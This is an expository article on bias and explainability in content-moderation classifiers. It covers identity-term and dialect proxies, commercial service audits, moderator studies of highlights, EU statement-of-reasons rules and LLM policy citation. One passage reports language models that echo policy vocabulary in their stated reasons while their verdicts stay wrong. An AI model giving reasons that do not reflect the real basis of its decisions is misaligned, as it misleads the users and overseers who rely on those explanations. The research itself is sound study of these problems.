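A classifier may rely on the word "you", the word may predict moderation, and the word may provoke people, but any of these can be true without the others. A model could keep relying on "you" after the platform changed its rules and the word stopped predicting moderation. "You" could also predict moderation on a platform whose classifier ignores pronouns and uses insults instead. Even if the model relies on "you" and the word predicts moderation, the word may never have provoked anybody.

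### An existing dispute

People who are already at odds tend to address each other more directly, and they are also more likely to end up trading insults. A causal diagram of this situation has two arrows:

- existing dispute → "you" in the opening messages
- existing dispute → later attack

No arrow runs from "you" to the attack. These invented figures for 1,000 conversations fit the diagram:

| | Conversations | Conversations that end in an attack |
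|---|---|---|
| Existing dispute, with "you" | 240 | 72 (30%) |
| Existing dispute, without "you" | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| No dispute, with "you" | 120 | 6 (5%) |
| No dispute, without "you" | 480 | 24 (5%) |

Overall, 22% of the conversations with "you" end in an attack, compared with 11% of those without it. A classifier that receives only the text predicts better if it uses the pronoun, and a faithful ranking will put "you" near the top. But if the platform persuaded everyone to stop writing "you", the same 150 conversations would still end in attacks. The toxicity scores would fall, so the platform might believe its campaign had worked.

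An analyst who knew which conversations began with a dispute could compare those with each other, and the rest with each other, and see that the pronoun made no difference. Usually nobody has recorded this, because the two editors may have quarrelled on another page months earlier. The real diagram could also have a third arrow, from "you" to the attack, but a feature ranking looks much the same with or without it.

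### How words that name groups came to raise toxicity scores

The best-documented proxies are identity terms, words that name a group of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Early toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, so treating the word as a sign of toxicity improved the model's predictions.

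The causal diagram has the same shape as before. Hostility towards gay people leads some users to write the word as an insult, and it also makes their comments toxic. When someone uses the word without hostility, the classifier still raises the comment's toxicity score.

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw tested this explanation by changing the data. They took 4,620 harmless passages containing identity terms from Wikipedia articles and added them to the 127,820 training comments. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages, and they trained each version ten times.

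| | Original data | With random passages | With identity-term passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in false positive rates between terms | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Variation in false negative rates between terms | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

A false positive is a harmless text that the model flags, and a false negative is a toxic one that it misses. The random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the identity terms and not from the extra text. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused at least part of the bias. But the variation in false positive rates fell by only 29%, possibly because encyclopedia articles read so differently from comments that the model learned little from them about how people use these words in conversation.

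Another option is to reweight the existing data. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) treat the imbalance as a kind of selection bias and give some training examples more weight than others to correct it. For example, to bring the toxic share of comments with "gay" down to the overall 9.6%, each toxic comment would need to count about a sixth as much as before, and each harmless one about twice as much.

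A biased score can affect users differently depending on how the platform uses it, even when the feature behind the bias is equally important to the score. If the platform removes everything above a threshold, people find it harder to discuss gay life there. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

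### Dialect and the people who label the data

A classifier can treat groups differently even when the messages don't mention one. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other.

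Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association:

| Training data | African American English tweets wrongly flagged | White-aligned English tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, label "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, label "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy can hide this. The classifier in the first row was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because the crowdworkers had labelled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that flagging one usually matched its label. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

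Both error rates treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct, but some of those labels may be wrong. Sap and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% among workers who also saw the dialect and to 30.1% among those told to consider race.

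The words were the same in all three conditions, so the instructions changed the labels. A classifier trained on the first group's answers would learn a stronger link between dialect and offence than one trained on the third group's, and a faithful ranking of its features would show that link. It's less clear which answers are right. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

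### Training a classifier to rely less on group terms

If a ranking reveals an unwanted proxy, the obvious remedy is to delete the words before training. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, compared this with a more selective method. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and added a penalty to the error that training minimises:

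total error = ordinary error + α × Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the attribution of a group term w, the sum runs over the listed terms in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still use a group term together with the words around it, but the penalty applies if the term raises the score by itself.

The list had 25 terms. As a test, the researchers collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained terms from it and assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations.

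| Version | F1 on Gab posts | Recall on Gab posts | News articles correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8% |
| Group terms deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1% |

Ordinary BERT flagged more than a fifth of the news articles. Deleting the terms more than halved that share, but the model then missed more real hate speech, because those terms help show when an insult is aimed at a group. The strong penalty did as well as deletion on the news articles without lowering recall. The weak penalty's gains in F1 are smaller than the variation between training runs.

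The importance ranking also changed. "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places and "homosexuality" 1,368, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20. The news articles are a better test of success than these drops, which aren't independent evidence because the training penalised high attributions for exactly these words. "Stayed" also rose 5,606 places into the top 20 despite having no obvious connection to hatred, so the model may have replaced some of its old proxies with new ones.

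### Error rates of commercial services

By the 2020s these biases were well known, but outsiders could not inspect the classifiers that companies sold. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, including HateXplain, which has mostly explicit hate speech, and ToxiGen, whose largely machine-written texts express prejudice without slurs.

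| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure is probably too low. ToxiGen had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts in this test, so the published accuracy of 70.3% would mean the service missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

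Errors on harmless texts varied widely depending on which group the text was about. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

These rates don't carry over to an ordinary comment section, where far fewer texts are hateful and most harmless ones are easy to recognise. They also depend on the threshold, which can drastically change measurements of bias, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts at the threshold used, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts.

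### Swapping only the group term

A service's error rates can differ between groups even if it doesn't react to the group terms, because the texts about one group may be harder to judge. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only one word in a sentence. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. The changed word must account for the different ratings, since the sentences are otherwise identical.

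Hartmann and colleagues used 34 such pairs of neutral terms. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts, then subtracted the score of the minority-term version from that of the majority-term version. A negative result means the minority term raises the score. The average was −0.24 for "gay", enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold, but only −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. Terms for Latin American people often had slightly lower scores than "white". The differences were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because those scores were already close to the maximum.

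The test requires that the two versions of a sentence differ in meaning only by the group mentioned. That holds for "My gay neighbour fixed the fence" but not for "He called me a terrorist because I'm Muslim", which describes a familiar kind of abuse and becomes puzzling if "Muslim" changes to "Christian". The HateXplain sentences are more realistic than the templates but also more likely to fail this requirement.

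The size of the change in score matters more than its direction. In *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2021) swapped male and female terms in comments and rescored them with a hate-speech model built by their own company, the consultancy PwC. The swap changed the score of 99.3% of the comments, at least in the fourth decimal place. Almost any edit changes a neural network's score a little, so counting changed scores isn't very informative.

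Google's service often flagged harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" had little effect. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors. A proxy can therefore be a group of related words, and testing only one of them will miss the effect of the others.

The researchers also computed Shapley values for the texts the services misclassified. Among the 50 terms that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. This analysis covered only mistakes, so it doesn't measure how much these terms matter in ordinary messages. In a sample the researchers read themselves, neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Jigsaw's earlier work on balancing its training data may be one reason for the difference.

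### Edits that change a moderation decision

Scores from a commercial service don't show what a platform does with a message. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) recorded decisions by AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They sent messages to private test channels in December 2024 and January 2025. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked only 22% of the hateful messages.

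The researchers then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it. AutoMod blocked all 110. Twitch's rules called for blocking the originals too, since they were already hateful, but AutoMod blocked the messages only after the slur was added. The reverse test used sensitive terms in educational or empowering sentences, which the rules allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

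This comes closer than any ranking to identifying the reason for a decision, but only for the part of the system that made it. Some messages disappeared before AutoMod could process them, so even a perfect feature ranking for AutoMod would not explain what happened to them. Most of these messages contained slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch filters them earlier, perhaps with a list of banned words. In tests on hate directed at people's sex, sexuality or gender, 55% of the messages disappeared this way.

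Replacing such tools with language models has not solved the problem so far. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. Agreement between the models and these judgements was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. All the systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Most of the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. One of the moderation systems was also designed for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

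Adding a sentence that permitted reclaimed language to the policy improved the F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.06 for hateful uses as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones, so part of the gain came from flagging less of everything. When Chance and Chang gave other models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models repeated the definitions' vocabulary in their written reasons for both verdicts. For two of the models, most of the changed verdicts became wrong. New wording in a model's reasons is therefore weak evidence that the basis for its verdicts has changed.

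### What the labels measure

A classifier learns to predict labels, and the process that produced them can raise or lower a feature's importance. In the game-chat data, every example ends with a message that a player reported. Suppose that messages with and without "you" are equally likely to be abusive, but players are quicker to report a message that addresses them. In this invented example, moderators uphold a report only if the message is abusive:

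| | Abusive messages reported | Harmless messages reported | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "you" | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Without "you" | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 77% |

A classifier trained on these reports would learn that "you" predicts an ignored report, even though the word has nothing to do with whether a message is abusive. The ranking would describe the players who report messages. It would also mislead a platform that used the classifier to scan all messages, including those nobody had reported.

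Feature importance also depends on how moderators make decisions. They follow the rules of a particular game or forum, so a swear word may be important in one dataset and irrelevant in another. They may also know things that are missing from the text, such as a player's earlier warnings. If players with many warnings tend to use a certain greeting, the greeting could become a predictor of moderator action even though no moderator objected to it.

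Datasets that rely on another toxicity classifier inherit some of its biases. Zhang and colleagues used Perspective to find Wikipedia conversations that might have ended in an attack, and crowdworkers then discarded the false alarms. Crowdworkers also checked the conversations that Perspective had scored as civil throughout, and the researchers discarded the 1% that were not civil. This kept some missed attacks out of the civil group but didn't add them to the attack group. An attack that scored below 0.6, perhaps because it was sarcastic or avoided swear words, therefore had little chance of entering the dataset as an attack. The early warning signs found in this dataset are mostly signs of attacks that Perspective could detect, and less overt hostility may begin differently.

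Searching by keyword has a similar effect. The smaller Twitter dataset in the dialect study began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Some of those terms are friendly in African American English, so harmless tweets in that dialect were more likely to be collected and mislabeled. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with neutral minority terms from the swap test had a hate label. A classifier trained on that dataset could easily learn the association that Dixon and colleagues had tried to remove years earlier.

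### What would show that a feature provokes attacks?

Matching the Wikipedia conversations in pairs rules out the page's subject as an explanation for the difference in pronouns, but not an old grudge between two editors. Zhang and colleagues also formed the pairs by outcome, not by wording. A more direct test would match conversations that open with "you" to similar ones that don't, then compare how many in each group derail. That test would still depend on the analyst knowing every way the conversations differ.

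Controlled edits, such as the group-term swaps, remove this uncertainty about the model, because the analyst decides exactly what changes. They can't show how people would have reacted to the edited message. Pronouns are also hard to edit in isolation. Changing "You removed the source" to "Someone removed the source" takes away the accusation along with the pronoun, so a lower score could be due to either.

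Randomised interventions give the strongest evidence about what causes people's behaviour. A platform could pick half its users at random and ask them to reconsider whenever they start a reply with "you". Existing disputes would be about equally common in both halves, so a clear difference in later attacks would have to come from the request. The pronoun might still not be the cause, since any request gives an angry person a moment to calm down. A third group, asked to check their spelling instead, would help separate the two effects.

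The experiment by Sap and colleagues had this kind of control, but they changed the instructions to people labelling tweets, so it is evidence about what causes labels, not what causes attacks. A trial on live conversations would also need people to judge the outcome. If the platform counted attacks with a classifier that relies on "you", the count could fall when users changed their pronouns, even if they were just as hostile.

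## Do importance rankings help moderators and users?

A ranking can describe a classifier accurately and still be useless to the person reading it. A developer wants to know whether the classifier relies on something it shouldn't. A moderator has seconds to decide whether to trust a score. A user whose message was removed wants to know which rule it broke and whether it's worth appealing.

Importance rankings are most useful to developers. If "gay" or "Muslim" is near the top of a global list, there is probably a problem in the training data, and a developer has the time and access to check by editing messages and scoring them again. A misleading entry wastes a little of the developer's time, but a missing one is more serious, for example when the classifier uses several related words as a shortcut and none of them ranks high.

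### Can highlighted words expose a classifier's mistakes?

Moderation tools can show local attributions to moderators as highlighted words. *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested whether this helps. The study recruited 480 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read 48 Wikipedia comments and guessed what share of people would call each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The correct answers came from 108 other people who had already rated the comments.

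The researchers deliberately included many comments that their classifier got wrong. They argued that an explanation is useful only if it helps people overrule the model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers. The classifier was right about 37.5% of these comments, while people working alone were right about 54.4%, so participants couldn't improve just by trusting it more.

Each of the six conditions had 80 participants. "Full" highlights marked everything the classifier treated as toxic, and "partial" highlights marked only one passage. "Keyword" highlights marked words with high coefficients in a separate logistic regression.

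| What participants saw | Correct | Guess too low | Guess too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Classifier's answer | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Answer and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Answer and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Answer and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

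Highlights did not improve accuracy in any condition. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the averages show no sign of one.

Highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. Participants who saw highlights without the classifier's answer underestimated toxicity more often and overestimated it less often. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the marked text and neglected the rest. This is a particular problem when the classifier misses abuse, because it then highlights little or nothing. Highlights also made participants more willing to reject the classifier's answer when it was "toxic" and less willing when it was "non-toxic".

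Participants did about as well with the keyword highlights, which came from a different model, as with highlights from the classifier whose answers they saw. Faithfulness may therefore have made little difference to these readers. However, the classifier scored about half of the comments as non-toxic, and those had few highlights in any version, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

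The only clear benefit was speed. Participants took 1.7 seconds longer per comment when they saw only the classifier's answer, and full highlights removed that delay. But the participants were untrained and were guessing other people's opinions, with no platform rules to apply. The classifier was also much less accurate on these comments than on the full dataset, where it was right 86% of the time.

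### Highlights that point to a rule

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a generic one and 800 with a structured one. A generic explanation described the rule that the post supposedly broke. A structured explanation marked phrases in the post and labelled their role under the policy. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would mark "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

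| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who were faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who were slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who used it consistently | 2 | 15 |

Structured explanations cut the moderators' average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 7.4%. That saves about 18 minutes over 800 posts, which would otherwise take four hours. The three moderators who were slower with structured explanations had all started with them, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred structured explanations.

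Neither type of explanation changed accuracy significantly. Accuracy is a weak measure here because 90% of the posts broke the policy, so always answering "violation" would have scored 90%. Without explanations, moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Calabrese and colleagues also ran two more useful checks, one on the harmless posts and one on the hateful posts with deliberately wrong explanations, and found no significant change in either group.

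A platform could save this much time with good explanations, but would not have done so with the software available at the time. The researchers took the explanations from human annotations and arranged for 80% of them to be correct, because the best published model for generating explanations had an F1 score of only 53%. Some moderators still complained about the errors.

A feature ranking could highlight "immigrants" and "parasites", but it wouldn't label one as the target and the other as the comparison. The Snapchat study had no condition with plain highlights, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from the labels and how much from marking the right words.

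In a later study, *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) included random highlights as a control. They recruited 100 people through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker, and each person judged about 63 texts. They used only texts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed. A language model highlighted either phrases that expressed hostile intent, such as a threat or an insulting comparison, or mentions of a group.

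| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67% | 27.0 |
| Hostile intent highlighted | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random "intent" highlights | 66% | 38.3 |
| Groups highlighted | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random "group" highlights | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random confidence figures | 67% | 33.7 |

Highlighting intent raised participants' accuracy by 12 percentage points, while highlighting words that name groups raised it by only one. Biased classifiers often rely on words that name groups, so a faithful explanation of such a classifier would highlight the words that helped participants least.

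A separate model produced the highlights in this study from the text, so they didn't explain the classifier. The result supports giving moderators information about the message, but the study didn't test whether information about the classifier helps. Participants also judged the classifier's confidence poorly, giving its real confidence figures an average rating of 3.08 out of 5 and random ones 3.12.

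Every aid slowed the crowdworkers down, but structured explanations made Snapchat's moderators faster. Professionals may need less time to interpret the labels because they already know the policy.

Highlights are less useful when abuse is only implied, because there may be no single phrase that expresses it. A sentence explaining the implied prejudice may work better. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations in a study with over 450 participants and found that they helped people detect subtle toxicity.

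### Following the model more often

Explanations can make people more accurate without helping them catch more of an AI system's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved participants' decisions because they followed the advice more often, but participants were no better at overriding it when it was wrong.

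This could mislead a platform that tests explanations with a fairly accurate classifier. Moderators' accuracy would rise if they merely deferred to the classifier more, and the platform might conclude that they had become better at checking it. Carton and colleagues avoided this problem by using comments that the classifier usually got wrong. A platform could instead report moderators' accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect scores.

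In the car experiment, some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photos and on the technical details. People trusted the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had ensured that the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases. A screen showing that SHAP and LIME highlight the same word could have a similar effect on moderators.

Changing the type of explanation may not help. In an experiment on assessing claims, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in over-reliance between types of explanation, including explanations of the system's uncertainty. Neither of these 2026 experiments involved moderation, and professionals may be harder to mislead, as Snapchat's moderators did not become significantly less accurate when the explanation was wrong.

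### What the law says a user should receive

For users in the European Union, the Digital Services Act sets out what an explanation must contain. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service to give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts content because it considers the content illegal or incompatible with its terms and conditions. This covers demotion, which makes a post less visible, as well as removal.

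*Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can seek redress

A list of influential words could help explain the facts behind a removal, but it doesn't identify the rule behind it. Suppose a game removes "kill him again, he's trash" and shows the player that "kill" and "trash" contributed most to the score. The platform may have applied a rule against threats or a rule against insults, or the classifier may have misread a remark about a monster in the game. If the classifier learned only to separate toxic messages from harmless ones, its output doesn't correspond to any particular rule.

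A classifier with a separate score for each rule would identify which rule the message was judged to break. The platform would still have to explain why the message broke that rule and why no exception applied, such as one for quoting someone else's abuse. If the top-ranked word is a proxy, such as the name of a group, a list of the top-ranked words would also suggest that the platform had removed the message for mentioning that group.

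Under Article 14 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), services must describe their moderation policies and tools, including any algorithmic decision-making, in their terms and conditions. A global feature ranking could add to that general description, but it can't replace the reasons for a particular decision.

The reasons platforms give are often vague too. Online platforms must send their statements of reasons for restricting content to a public EU database, without the content itself. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of these statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law. It also cites research that found that explanations were formulaic and that almost half of the platforms studied gave no meaningful information beyond a mandatory category. Under the law, statements should be "as precise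 and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", but the law sets no benchmark.

Highlighting a phrase would make a generic statement more specific if the statement also named the rule and connected the phrase to it. Structured explanations like those tested at Snapchat come close to this.

### Quoting the clause

Language models that take a written policy as input can quote a clause as the stated reason for a decision. This is probably more useful to users than to moderators, because moderators know the rules and users may never have read them. At Snapchat, 20 of the 25 moderators looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and three ignored them.

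Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy, divided into 177 rules. The best model reached an F1 score of only 0.60 on random posts. It did better on posts that Bluesky had left up but that resembled posts it had moderated. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.83 on these, while flagging every post would score 0.51.

The researchers then asked models to justify their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated and to quote the relevant parts of the policy. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave the same verdict, they tended to cite the same rules, with a correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When their verdicts differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. Forty percent of the rules were never cited by either model, although many of them may not have been relevant to these posts.

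The citations made some disagreements easier to understand. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. A user could use such a citation to argue on appeal that an exception applied. Knowing only that a swear word had added 0.3 to a score would make an appeal much harder.

It's less clear how often the models cited the right clause. Two of the researchers judged which citations were better in cases where the models' verdicts differed, and their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25). Nobody had decided in advance which clauses were correct, so the study measured consistency and preference more than accuracy. A quoted clause may also have had little to do with the verdict, a problem covered in an earlier section.

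Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers supplied detailed rules from Hive, whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. A platform that quoted such rules to a user could be citing text the user had no chance to read before posting.

Matching rules to official categories is also difficult. Ranucci and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to match passages from the terms of 31 services to the EU database's categories. In the 75 passages they checked by hand, only 30% of the model's category assignments matched the researcher's, and the model found 43% of the categories the researcher had assigned.

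These figures don't show that the model was wrong in every other case. There was only one annotator, who had no formal legal training, and the categories overlap. For example, the catch-all category for other violations includes age restrictions, which also fall under protection of minors. A platform could therefore quote the right clause to a user and still report the decision under a category from which outsiders learn very little.

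### Correct scores in unreadable charts

Even a correct attribution is useless if the reader can't tell which word it belongs to. As an earlier section described, standard SHAP and LIME charts garbled Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian labels. Zia and Malik also tested the usual workaround, which joins the letters and reverses their order before drawing the chart. It fixed the Arabic, Persian and Hebrew labels, but text-recognition software misread 99.8% of the Urdu characters, slightly more than with no correction. The Urdu font lacked the characters that the workaround substituted.

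In June 2026, an update to the plotting library Matplotlib largely fixed the default charts but broke the workaround, because it reversed letters that the workaround had already reversed. Error rates rose to between 82% and 84% in Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, and remained very high in Urdu, at 98%. The program gave no warning, so a moderation team could have updated its software and started producing unreadable explanations without noticing.

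Zia and Malik wrote software that draws the labels correctly with both the old and new versions of Matplotlib. But it draws them as images, so screen readers can't read them. The charts also still run from left to right, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether native speakers find them easier to understand.
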